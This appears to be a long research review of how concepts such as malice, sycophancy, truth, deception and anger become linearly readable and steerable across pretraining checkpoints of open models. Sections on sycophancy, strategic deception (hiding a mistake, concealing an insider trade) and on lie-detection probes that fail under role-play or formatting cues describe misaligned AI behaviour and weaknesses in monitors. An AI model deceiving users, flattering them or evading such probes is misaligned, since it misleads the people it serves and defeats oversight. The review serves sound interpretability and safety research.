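| Final base model | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |
| The assistant itself | +19.4 | +20.1 | +20.6 | +8.6 |

The conclusion holds best for sycophancy, where the earliest vector had two-thirds as much effect as the final base model's vector. The earliest evil vector had a statistically significant effect, but at 0.09 points it was too small to matter in practice. No impoliteness vector from before 2.97 trillion tokens had a significant effect.

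The evil vector's weak effect is partly due to the assistant's post-training. The vector taken at 29.4 billion tokens of pretraining raised the score by only 1.4 points in the finished OLMo 3 assistant, but by 11.9 points in the version that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. The vector was the same in both tests, so the later stages of post-training must have made the model less responsive to it. Most of the change came from preference tuning, after which the vector added only 2.9 points.

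### The replication in Apertus

The team repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus 8B. The first checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, is too late to confirm the early onset in OLMo 3, but the results show that the vectors aren't specific to one model family. At that checkpoint, steering had significant effects for evil (+10.9) and impoliteness (+22.9). Steering for sycophancy first had a significant effect at 630 billion tokens.

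In the finished Apertus assistant, early vectors again had less effect than late ones. The impoliteness vectors had consistent effects only from 2.1 trillion tokens onward, and the sycophancy vectors only from 2.9 trillion. The evil vectors never added more than about 9 points. Sadism grew during pretraining in Apertus as well, but indirect sycophancy didn't decline.

### Sycophancy as a character and as a habit

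A vector that makes Alex flatter his manager doesn't show that the model itself gives in to users. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured that habit at 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. They showed each model a short moral account, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They then wrote the assistant's verdict themselves, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another. Next, the user either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They call the difference capitulation:

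capitulation = P(switch after disagreement) − P(switch after a neutral remark)

The neutral remark matters because weak models often change their answers for no reason. At the end of its main pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B changed its answer with an average probability of 0.46 after the neutral remark alone.

Capitulation rose at different stages in different models. In OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 0.24 at the end of the main stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps (about 4 billion tokens) of midtraining. Instructions enter the data at midtraining, but other things change at the same time. In Apertus, capitulation stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning. In K2-Horizon, it was already present at the first checkpoint tested.

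OLMo 3 therefore had a usable direction for a sycophantic character after 12.6 billion tokens, but its tendency to give in to users rose sharply only after 5.9 trillion tokens.

Base models can also look sycophantic for other reasons. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three model families at each main stage of training. The results for OLMo 3 7B were:

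| Benchmark | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in advice | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning isn't the main source of sycophancy, because scores were already high after supervised fine-tuning. The base model's 78% is harder to interpret. The benchmark counts how often a model changes its answer after an objection, but doesn't subtract the changes that a neutral remark would cause, which Huang and Cai found to be common in base models. The opinion test offers two options, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree with it about half the time.

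The kind of pressure matters too. According to Huang and Cai's summary, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that base models rarely gave up their own correct answers when a user simply challenged them, while post-trained models did. Following a suggestion in the prompt appears earlier. Huang and Cai cite another study in which OLMo 2 began to do so within a few billion tokens. (The sycophancy probes that Wu and Wei compared across model sizes measured something closer to truth.)

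### Four things called deception

Deception is harder to date because researchers use the word for several different things.

| Kind | Example | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | It names Sydney as the capital of Australia because it has the fact wrong | nothing beyond a mistake |
| Instructed lying | It knows the capital but gives a wrong answer because the prompt tells it to lie | knowledge of the truth and obedience |
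| Depicting a deceiver | It writes a scene in which a thief lies to the police | a representation of the thief |
| Strategic deception | It hides a mistake from its user because admitting it would have a cost | sensitivity to what the user will believe and what follows |

A common definition separates lies from mistakes. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) call a statement a lie if the model believes it is false. They define a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie.

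Following an instruction to lie is weak evidence of a tendency to deceive. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), models that readily lied when told to didn't necessarily lie when they had only an incentive to.

Strategic deception is the hardest of these traits to establish. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program trades and conceals the trade, although it has no aim of misleading anyone.

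Shkolnikov proposes comparing a false denial by a model that made the trade, which can benefit the model, with a false confession by a model that didn't, which gains it nothing. If the model favours the false report only when it benefits from it, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone affects its choice. If it favours false reports in both cases, it may just be inaccurate. Even a positive result wouldn't show where the goal came from, because a prompt that assigns the model the role of a trader under pressure may have supplied it.

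### One probe for several kinds of lie

If deception had a single direction, a probe trained on one kind of lie should detect the others. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested this on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. They trained one linear probe on general examples of honest and deceptive answers and applied it to four kinds of lie. They also trained a separate probe on each kind.

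| The lie | AUROC, general probe | AUROC, probe trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim about itself, such as being human, to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, which its training taught it to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question it can answer | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

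The general probe did worse than guessing on the last two, mostly scoring honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The specialised probes did well, so the activations did contain usable information. Besides their training data, those probes had the advantage of reading the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. They may also have learned quirks of each dataset.

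A probe meant to detect dishonesty can easily pick up wording instead. Of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 were claims that it didn't know the answer. Al Zami and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.92 just by checking for such a claim, without using any activations. They then compared only lies and honest answers that used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

They tested those answers with directions that resemble persona vectors, computed from the difference between deceptive and honest characters. The three main versions of these directions did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen. Another direction, which contrasted questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, separated the lies from the honest denials in two of four models and narrowly in a third. For this kind of lie, whether the model can answer the question is more informative than whether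 it is playing a deceptive character.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to find a better general probe for deception. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with pairs of prompts that told the model to be honest or dishonest, varying the kind of dishonesty, and tested them on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because they chose the probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test on newly generated examples of 16 kinds of deception, the probe designed for each kind beat the standard one in 12 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight.

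Role-play also causes errors in lie-detection probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight existing probes they tested could tell these false answers from an ordinary assistant's true ones. The probes could have done so by detecting the character, so the researchers put the same character description before both the true and false answers. One probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B then fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

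In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Seven of the eight probes scored below chance, which suggests that they partly tracked whether an answer followed the instruction. The exception was a probe that gave reversed results on other tests.

These failures don't prove that a general probe is impossible. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the model was instructed to give the wrong answer, and it scored at least 0.90 in both role-play tests on all three models they studied. But that probe detects statements that contradict what the assistant would normally say. It flags an actor's lines as readily as a lie meant to mislead a user, so it detects falsehood better than deceptive intent.

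### Deception during pretraining

No published study appears to have tracked deception across pretraining checkpoints. The closest work on timing, *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), looks for signals that predict deception within a single agent run, before the agent has decided what to report.

Truth and malice are partial stand-ins for deception. Many lies are false statements, and in OLMo 3 7B some information about truth transferred to new topics after 42 billion tokens. But a truth direction doesn't distinguish lies from honest mistakes, and it misses deception that uses true statements.

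Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a definition of evil that includes deception as a means of causing harm. In one of their examples, Alex advises a friend who has found a wallet to "make up some story about finding it". The evil vector therefore probably covers some depictions of deceivers, and it is available in OLMo 3 from 12.6 billion tokens of pretraining. But many lies are kind or merely convenient, and the results on denials of knowledge suggest that directions based on deceptive characters can miss a lie that sounds like an honest answer.

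We can't infer when a model starts to represent deception from when it starts to represent truth and malice. A model could represent truth and malice without representing the mismatch between what a speaker believes and what they say that makes a statement a lie.

The usual definition of a lie also assumes a default speaker whose beliefs the model can contradict. An assistant has such a speaker, at least roughly, but a base model continues a flat-earther's blog as readily as a physicist's lecture, so it's unclear whose beliefs should count. A base model's statements about itself also vary with the prompt. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that the rate of denials in OLMo's self-reports differed by 32 to 50 percentage points between five ways of framing the prompt. The gap appeared within the first billion tokens and was still 43 points after four trillion.

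Strategic deception is even harder to test in a base model, because any goal in the text normally belongs to a character. Shkolnikov argues that giving a character an objective doesn't give the model that objective. Early checkpoints also can't follow an instruction to lie or keep track of what a listener knows, so a failure to deceive would be weak evidence about what they represent.

Researchers could more easily test when a model begins to represent lying by characters. They could start with the sentence "Anna thinks the box is full and tells Ben that it is full" and independently set each "full" to "full" or "empty". Anna lies in the two versions where the words differ. Both words appear equally often in lies and in honest reports, so neither word alone shows whether Anna is lying. Researchers could run a linear probe on such sentences at every checkpoint.

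## Does a concept become steerable when it becomes readable?

Steering along a direction works only if the model's later layers respond to it, but a probe can detect the direction even if they don't. A concept could therefore be readable long before it is steerable. Two studies differ widely on when steering works. In OLMo 3 7B, vectors for three character traits worked after 12.6 billion tokens of training. In Crystal (also called CrystalCoder), steering towards anger had no notable effect until nearly a trillion tokens.

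### Six emotions in Crystal

*Linear Steerability in Language Models* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, used checkpoints of Crystal spaced 15,000 steps, or 65 billion tokens, apart. The researchers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on conversations so that it would reply to messages. Without this step, a base model responded to an insult with a notice about a New Zealand band's new album.

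ChatGPT wrote 1,500 short scenarios that evoke anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or disgust. For each emotion, the researchers paired scenarios that evoke it with scenarios that evoke another. A compliment from a friend might be paired with someone cutting in line, for example. They then followed these steps:

1. Record the activations at the last token of each prompt.
2. Subtract the two activations in each of 256 pairs and normalise the differences.
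3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most.
4. Multiply this direction by 40 and add it to the activations in the top ten layers while the model replies to a message.
5. Ask ChatGPT to rate the emotion in the reply, on a scale where 10 is the steered reply of CrystalChat, the finished assistant.

Steering towards anger began to work at about 68% of training, and its effect then rose sharply. Earlier checkpoints could already express anger when a prompt asked for it. Steering towards fear also worked relatively early. Steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and its effects were weaker and still inconclusive at the end of training, so the study gives little basis for ranking those three.

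The researchers also took the dot product of each direction with the model's activations on new prompts to score how well the two matched. For anger, the scores looked like noise before 48% of training and exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers after 68%. They conclude that a concept becomes steerable as it becomes linearly separable.

This doesn't show that anger was unreadable until then. The score uses the same PCA direction as the steering, so both tests fail if PCA misses the concept, even if a trained probe would find it. The prompts also name the emotion, so a high score may partly reflect the word "anger". The study does show that expressing an emotion on request and responding to a particular steering vector can develop at different times.

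### Facts and common sense

The team ran a similar experiment on four multiple-choice exams. They found directions by contrasting questions followed by a correct answer with questions followed by a wrong one. Early in training, steering with these directions lowered the model's accuracy. Later it raised accuracy, but the date varied widely:

| Exam | Main ability tested, according to the study | Steering helps from | Largest jump between layers |
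|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | factual knowledge | 65% | 63% |
| RACE | finding information in a passage | 90% | 93% |
| ARC-Easy | common sense | 98% | 100% |
| ARC-Challenge | common sense | 99% | 99% |

The last column gives the checkpoint at which the score rises most from one layer to the next. She and colleagues suggest using such jumps as an easily computed sign that steering is about to work. The jump comes close to when steering begins to help, but for RACE and ARC-Easy it comes afterward, so it isn't a reliable advance warning.

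These directions may represent something other than truth. They could partly encode a difference in wording, because prompts with correct answers ended with a question about how likely the statement was to be true, and prompts with wrong answers ended with a question about how likely it was to be false. The researchers describe the directions as representing the model's attempt to answer correctly.

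### The date in tokens

*Crystal* reports three training stages of 79,721, 214,387 and 27,590 steps, with code making up 63% of the data in the second. The steerability paper's percentages probably cover only the second stage, because those in one of its tables match step counts divided by 214,387. In that case, 68% is about 0.98 trillion tokens. If the percentages cover the whole run, 68% is about 0.95 trillion.

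The date of onset hardly changes, but the study's first checkpoint would come after about 410 billion tokens instead of 65 billion. The study then could not show whether anger was steerable during the first stage and stopped being steerable when most of the data became code.

### Two ways of steering

On either count, Crystal needed at least 75 times as much text as OLMo 3 7B before steering worked. But the two studies differ in nearly every part of the procedure:

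| | Crystal | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | PCA on ready-made prompts | difference of means on text the model generated |
| Strength | fixed at 40 | 0.3 or 0.5 of the typical activation length |
| Layers steered | ten | one |
| Model steered | checkpoint fine-tuned on conversations | unmodified checkpoint |
| Training data before onset | general text, then mostly code | web pages, papers, code and other text |
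| Judge's scale | 0 to 10, relative to CrystalChat | 0 to 100, minus the unsteered score |
| Concepts | six emotions | four character traits |

### The extraction method

PCA can miss a concept that the difference of means finds. Suppose four pairs of prompts give the differences (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3), where the first number carries anger and the second carries unrelated variation. Their average is (1, 0), which contains only anger. PCA returns the direction with the largest sum of squares, which is the unrelated one, at 36 against 4 for anger. If anger's contribution to each difference grows from 1 to 4, its sum rises to 64 and PCA returns the anger direction instead.

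PCA can therefore make a gradual change in the model look like a sudden onset. (The example omits normalisation and assumes that PCA doesn't first subtract the average difference, which would remove anger entirely.) Crystal's results fit this explanation, because the first principal component initially explained about as much variation as the next few and became dominant only later.

However, she and colleagues report that the difference of means can give similar patterns of scores across layers and checkpoints. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they didn't test whether the difference of means would steer the model earlier.

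The texts used to find the directions may matter more than the formula. Moskvoretskii and colleagues averaged activations from passages in which OLMo 3 was already writing as a malicious or rude character. The Crystal directions come from the end of a prompt about an emotion's intensity, where the model is about to rate the emotion rather than express it. A direction for recognising anger doesn't necessarily make a model write angrily. Neither study tested whether this difference matters at early checkpoints.

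### A fixed push

If activations grow longer during training, a fixed push of 40 becomes weaker relative to them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling their pushes. Pushes in successive layers also accumulate in the residual stream. Ten pushes of 40 add up to 400 if they are parallel and about 126 if they are perpendicular.

In the CrystalChat examples, a small increase in steering strength can change the reply abruptly. With a coefficient of 40, steering towards happiness in seven layers left the reply almost unchanged, while steering in 11 layers made it effusively affectionate. Sadness behaved similarly. Steering towards anger produced a reproach with five layers and a stream of insults with seven. A modest change in activation length between checkpoints could therefore make a concept seem to become steerable suddenly, and anger may seem to emerge before sadness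 partly because it needs weaker steering.

In the exam experiments, the push at early checkpoints lowered accuracy, so it probably wasn't too weak, at least there. It may have been too strong, or the directions may have been mostly noise. The emotion ratings can't show which, because incoherent text and an ordinary polite reply would both score low for anger.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for steering strength. It describes 40 as the setting for all experiments, but lists the most effective value as about 10 for Crystal and 3 for Amber. It mentions activation scale as a possible reason for the difference between the models but doesn't investigate it. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that using a fixed strength delayed the apparent onset of steerability.

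Scaling the push to the typical activation length doesn't completely solve the problem. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered early Apertus checkpoints towards evil, a push of half that length made the model incoherent. They used 0.2 times the length for checkpoints up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 times for later ones. To compare fairly when concepts become steerable, a researcher would need to try several strengths at every checkpoint and compare the strongest effects that leave the text coherent.

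### Fine-tuning on conversations

Each Crystal checkpoint received only light fine-tuning, although the exact amount is unclear. The paper reports using a tenth of the conversation data, which would be about 46 million tokens, but its listed settings amount to only half a million tokens. Fine-tuning raised ARC-Challenge accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points at any checkpoint, so it didn't add much knowledge.

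The team also repeated the fine-tuning with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower. In the exam tasks, the scores for the directions still rose over pretraining, so the choice of learning rate probably didn't create the trend. The team didn't run this check on the anger experiment.

Even light training on polite conversations could hide an emotion that was already steerable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 weakened steering towards impoliteness, the closest of their four traits to anger, but not towards the other three. Their results from unmodified checkpoints also show that steering doesn't require prior fine-tuning, at least when the model only has to continue a story. No one has tested whether fine-tuning delayed the onset in Crystal.

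### Crystal's training data

A change in the data didn't trigger the onset of anger. On either reading of the percentages, 68% falls in the second stage, hundreds of billions of tokens after the switch to mostly code. A shortage of ordinary language doesn't explain the timing either. By then the model had been trained on roughly 550 billion tokens of text other than code, over 40 times the total text OLMo 3 had been trained on when its trait vectors emerged.

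The large share of code could still have weakened or moved directions that formed earlier. Amber provides a partial check because Liu and colleagues shuffled its data before training instead of dividing it into stages. When She and colleagues scored the six emotions at every 10% of Amber's run, they found a pattern similar to Crystal's, so the pattern does not require a staged data mix. But the published check includes only these scores, with no curve showing when steering began to work in Amber.

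The learning rate fell over time in both models, so the Amber results don't rule it out as a cause of the late rise in scores. There is also reason to doubt that the scores measure readability in general, because Qian and colleagues' probes for toxicity and four other concepts did well early in Amber's training.

### The judge and the concept

The same small effect can look different on different judges' scales. In OLMo 3, the first significant effect for evil was 9.7 points out of 100, or about one point on Crystal's ten-point scale, which could easily look like no effect on a graph of ChatGPT's ratings. The size of the measured effect also depends on the judge. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-4.1-mini to select texts and score the results, one of their effects in the final base model rose from 19 points to about 46.

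The scale can explain part of the gap between the studies, but it doesn't easily explain the sharp rise at 68%, since ChatGPT rated every Crystal checkpoint the same way. The reference reply came from the finished assistant, so ChatGPT may have given higher scores to replies that resembled it.

The choice of concept is also unlikely to explain most of the gap. Steering OLMo 3 towards impoliteness produced openly contemptuous remarks by 21 billion tokens, so hostile language doesn't always become steerable late. Crystal's scores also rose late for refusal and the exam tasks, so the delay isn't specific to emotions. The task may matter more, because replying angrily as an assistant is different from continuing a story about a rude character.

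### Reconciling the dates

The published results rule out a change in the data as the trigger for anger's onset and make the fine-tuning learning rate an unlikely cause. The effects of the extraction method, the fixed strength, conversation training and the judge's scale are inferred. The most likely explanation is that the Crystal vectors were poor or badly scaled at early checkpoints, because the exam results show that early pushes disrupted the model without steering it.

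The 68% figure is therefore best read as the point at which one kind of vector, at one strength, began to steer Crystal. It isn't good evidence that models generally need a trillion tokens before anger is steerable. In OLMo 3, harm directions began to work at an intermediate point, about 419 billion tokens, but that experiment tested whether directions from early in training could steer the finished assistant.

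Neither the Crystal study nor the OLMo 3 study trained ordinary probes for the same concepts at the same checkpoints, so we don't know how long after becoming readable an emotion or trait becomes steerable. The delay could be short in OLMo 3, since the first usable trait vectors appeared as soon as the model could write suitable text.

### Information the model doesn't need

A concept might become readable before it becomes steerable because a probe can read information that the later layers barely use. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested how much of an activation a model needs for its predictions. They used eight checkpoints from each of seven models: three small Pythia models, OLMo-1B and three models that fill in masked words.

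They first split each activation into components, each consisting of a fixed direction v_i and its strength u_i for the current token. They then rebuilt the activation while turning some components down:

ĥ = b + Σ z_i u_i v_i

Here b is a constant, and each z_i is a number from 0 (remove the component) to 1 (keep it in full). An optimiser chose these numbers by minimising

damage + 0.001 Σ z_i

The second term penalises keeping components. The researchers defined damage in several ways, including error in the rebuilt activation and change in the model's predictions. They also trained a linear map from the activation directly to the model's output stage and measured the change in that map's predictions. Finally, they put the rebuilt activations into the model and tested it on new text.

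| What the optimiser tried to preserve | Share of component budget kept | Error in the activation | Drop in the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 points |
| Predictions through the linear map | 83.4% | 0.270 | 0.47 points |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 points |

The figures are medians across models. An error of 1 is as bad as replacing every activation with the average, so the third method rebuilt the activations very poorly but barely changed the predictions.

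This is possible because the model isn't equally sensitive to all directions. For small changes, and in the simplest case where the directions act independently, the shift in predictions is roughly

shift ≈ ½ Σ g_i Δ_i²

where Δ_i is the change along direction i and g_i is the model's sensitivity to it. Suppose an activation has a component of length 10 with sensitivity 0.0002 and a component of length 1 with sensitivity 0.5. Removing the first loses 99% of the activation's squared length but shifts the predictions by only 0.01. Removing the second loses 1% and shifts them by 0.25.

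The same approximation suggests how a concept could be readable but hard to steer. A probe needs only a consistent difference along the concept's direction, which can exist even when the model is not very sensitive to that direction. In that case, only a very strong push along it will change the output.

The percentage ranged from 0.6% in OLMo-1B to 46.6% in the smallest Pythia model, so the 6.6% is not a general measure of how much information models use. The percentages also depend on the penalty, which was the same for all models and all kinds of damage even though their numerical scales differ.

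Bernas and colleagues also intervened narrowly, changing only what one block within a layer adds to the residual stream, at one token per text. The rest of the stream therefore carried information past the change. Predictions may have survived partly because that block mattered little for that token. Information that isn't needed to predict the next word may also be useful later in the text, as with the sentiment that Pythia stores on commas.

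The study doesn't show when any concept emerges. In the Pythia models and OLMo-1B, the chosen masks changed predictions more at later checkpoints, but in one of the masked language models their effect shrank. The components are unlabeled, and the researchers didn't test whether any of them represents malice, truth, harm or another safety-relevant concept. The results make it plausible that a probe could read such a concept before the model uses it much, but confirming this would require testing that concept's direction at each checkpoint.

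## What decides the order?

Researchers have measured when about a dozen safety-relevant concepts become linearly represented, but they used different models, tests and thresholds. Each range in the table starts at the last checkpoint that failed the test and ends at the first that passed.

| Concept | Model | Test | Threshold | Onset (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | OLMo 2 1B | linear probe, mean over layers | accuracy 0.70 | 0 to 2.1B |
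| Sentiment | OLMo 2 1B | the same | accuracy 0.70 | 2.1B to 4.2B |
| Moral meaning in context | OLMo 2 1B | the same | accuracy 0.70 | 8.4B to 10.5B |
| Grammar | OLMo 2 1B | the same | accuracy 0.70 | 10.5B to 12.6B |
| Moral meaning in unseen constructions | OLMo 2 1B | linear probe on a type of sentence absent from its training data | accuracy 0.70 | 4.2B to 6.3B |
| Malice, sycophancy, impoliteness | OLMo 3 7B | steering the same checkpoint | p < 0.05 | 8.4B to 12.6B |
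| Humour | OLMo 3 7B | steering at another layer, with a weaker push | p < 0.05 | 21B to 29.4B |
| Truth of preceding statements | Pythia-6.9B | linear probe | AUROC 0.70 | 21B to 42B |
| Truth on new topics | OLMo 3 7B | linear probe | AUROC 0.70 | by 42B, the first checkpoint tested |
| Factual relations | OLMo 7B | linear map, tested by edits | causality 0.9 | by 41B if common, not by 2T if rare |
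| Harm, in a direction that still works after post-training | OLMo 3 7B | difference of means, tested at other checkpoints | none fixed | about 336B |
| Anger | Crystal | steering after light fine-tuning | none fixed | about 950B to 980B |
| Refusal | OLMo 2 1B | steering | effective control of refusals | after pretraining |

Only the first four rows share a model, a method and a threshold, and even their datasets differ in how much single words reveal about the concept. Malice, sycophancy and impoliteness are also directly comparable, but they tie. Most other differences could come from the methods. For example, the table doesn't show that OLMo 3 represented malice before truth, because the truth study's first checkpoint was at 42 billion tokens.

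Three differences in timing still need explaining. In OLMo 2 1B, loaded words and sentiment became readable before grammar and moral meaning in context. Common factual relations became linear before rare ones. In the OLMo models, an effective refusal direction seems to have formed only in post-training, after a direction for harm. Researchers have offered four kinds of explanation: how often a concept appears in the data, how complex it is, how much it helps prediction, and reorganisations of the whole network.

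### Data frequency

If frequency decides the order, common concepts should become linearly represented earlier than rare ones, and adding examples of a concept should make this happen sooner. For a fact, a researcher can count how often the subject and object appear together, and those counts predict well how linearly the model represents it. An abstract concept such as harm has no such pair, so the researcher has to choose what to count.

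| What to count | Problem |
|---|---|
| Words from a list, such as "murder" and "fraud" | includes crime statistics and misses a politely worded scam |
| Passages that a classifier labels harmful | repeats the classifier's mistakes |
| Harmful and harmless passages on the same subject | matches what a probe has to separate, but is hard to find automatically |
| Tokens that are easier to predict if the model recognises harm | measures usefulness as well as frequency |

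The choice of what to count can reverse the prediction. Nearly every sentence in ordinary text is grammatical, so a count of grammatical sentences predicts that grammar should become readable very early. But a probe for grammar has to separate grammatical sentences from malformed ones, which are rare, so a count of malformed sentences predicts that grammar should become readable late.

No published study appears to have made any of these counts for an abstract concept and compared them with its onset. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the order of their character traits partly to prevalence, but didn't measure it. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) does the same for academic subjects. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a few active features, on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to exam questions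 at 25 checkpoints. Features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the first steps, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business were inactive until about step 10,000 (21 billion tokens). The researchers suggest that numerical, symbolic and formal language is especially common in the training data.

Their results are weak evidence for that. The autoencoder activates exactly one of its 512 features for each text, even when the network has learned nothing, so some of the early activity could be accidental. Economics and business also fall into different groups, although the same feature, labelled "Business and Economic Dynamics", best matches both.

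### An experiment with toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of frequency by changing the training data. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added posts from the forum 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so the total rose to as much as 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

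To measure how readable toxicity was, they trained a linear probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, using 8,960 statements from ToxiGen. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More heads also had especially accurate probes, which matters because the team steered only the 30 best heads.

The effect on steering was much larger. The scores below are the average toxicity of the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

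| Training data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data wrote more toxic text by default, but steering away from toxicity worked far better on it. Weak steering left the two models with almost the same loss on ordinary text (2.65 with 4chan and 2.63 without). Strong steering left the 4chan model with a higher loss (3.23 compared with 2.88). With more than 10% 4chan data, toxicity after steering rose again, although the models kept getting better at recognising toxic text. Extra examples can therefore keep making a concept easier to detect after they stop making it easier to steer.

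A smaller experiment suggests why frequency might matter. A network with more features than dimensions can't make all their directions perpendicular, so steering along one direction also disturbs others. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

Each v is a direction of length 1, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means that two features share a direction. In a tiny transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, rare features began with higher entanglement than common ones. As the researchers added data for the rare features, the entanglement of those features fell towards the level of the others, about 0.8.

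The OLMo-1B experiment is good causal evidence that the training mixture affects how readable and steerable toxicity is. It is weaker evidence about the effect of toxicity's frequency, because 4chan posts also differ from C4 in slang, style and subject. The posts come from a political board, so they may mention ToxiGen's minority groups unusually often. Adding harmless posts on the same subjects would have provided a control. The experiment also compares only finished models. A concept that ends up easier to read may have become readable sooner, but testing this would require checkpoints from during training.

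### Complexity

If the complexity explanation is right, probes should be able to predict labels that depend on one word earlier in training than labels that depend on several. The order in OLMo 2 1B fits this prediction. So does a result from Pythia-160M. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", Ge and colleagues found that features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the phrase between the subject and its verb.

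A plausible reason that single words come first is that even an untrained network distinguishes one word from another. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most of the features that Ge and colleagues found were already present in the random weights. Training then only has to give similar verbs similar activations to make loaded verbs readable. Moral meaning in context also requires the model to learn to move information between words and combine it.

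Some information that depends on context still becomes readable very early. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, gave Pythia-6.9B sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and trained a probe at the last token to tell whether the subject was singular or plural. The probe was almost perfect by step 512 (1.1 billion tokens), whereas even sentiment became readable in OLMo 2 1B only after 2.1 billion. A probe given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance, because the test nouns were absent from the probe's training data. The model had therefore learned which nouns were plural and carried that information past another noun. The simple sentence templates probably made this easier, but concepts that depend on context don't always become readable late.

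Complexity is also easy to assign after the fact. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call malice "shallow" and say that humour requires pragmatic competence, an understanding of how people use language in context. If humour had emerged first, someone could have argued that recognising malice requires understanding motives and plans, while a pun can depend on a single word. A fair test would have to score each concept's complexity before measuring its onset.

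The lexical floor is one such score, but it belongs to a dataset rather than a concept. Reblitz-Richardson describes the order in OLMo 2 as one of "semantic complexity", but acknowledges that it follows the lexical floors. The features in Pythia avoid this problem because they don't depend on labelled datasets, but rated complexity explained only about a tenth of the variation in when they peaked.

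### Usefulness for prediction

Pretraining rewards a model for recognising a concept only if doing so improves its predictions. The average benefit is

benefit per token = share of tokens where the concept helps × average fall in loss on those tokens

A concept that lowers the loss by 0.01 on one token in 100 reduces the average loss by 0.0001, and so does one that lowers it by 1 on one token in 10,000. If usefulness decides the order, these two concepts should emerge at about the same time despite a hundredfold difference in frequency.

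*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) explains why a concept that helps prediction should become linearly represented at all. The paper assumes that each word corresponds to a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or not and male or female. A text determines some of these concepts and leaves others open.

The first part of the argument concerns texts that leave a concept open. Take "The ruler of the kingdom is a", which doesn't reveal the ruler's gender. As explained earlier, the logarithm of the ratio between two words' probabilities is the dot product of the activation h with the difference between the words' output vectors. Suppose male words are three times as likely as female ones in every such text. Then

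h · (u_king − u_queen) = h · (u_man − u_woman) = ln 3

for every activation h from a text that leaves gender open. The two differences have the same dot product with all these activations, so they are identical within the space that the activations span. Gender therefore has one direction there.

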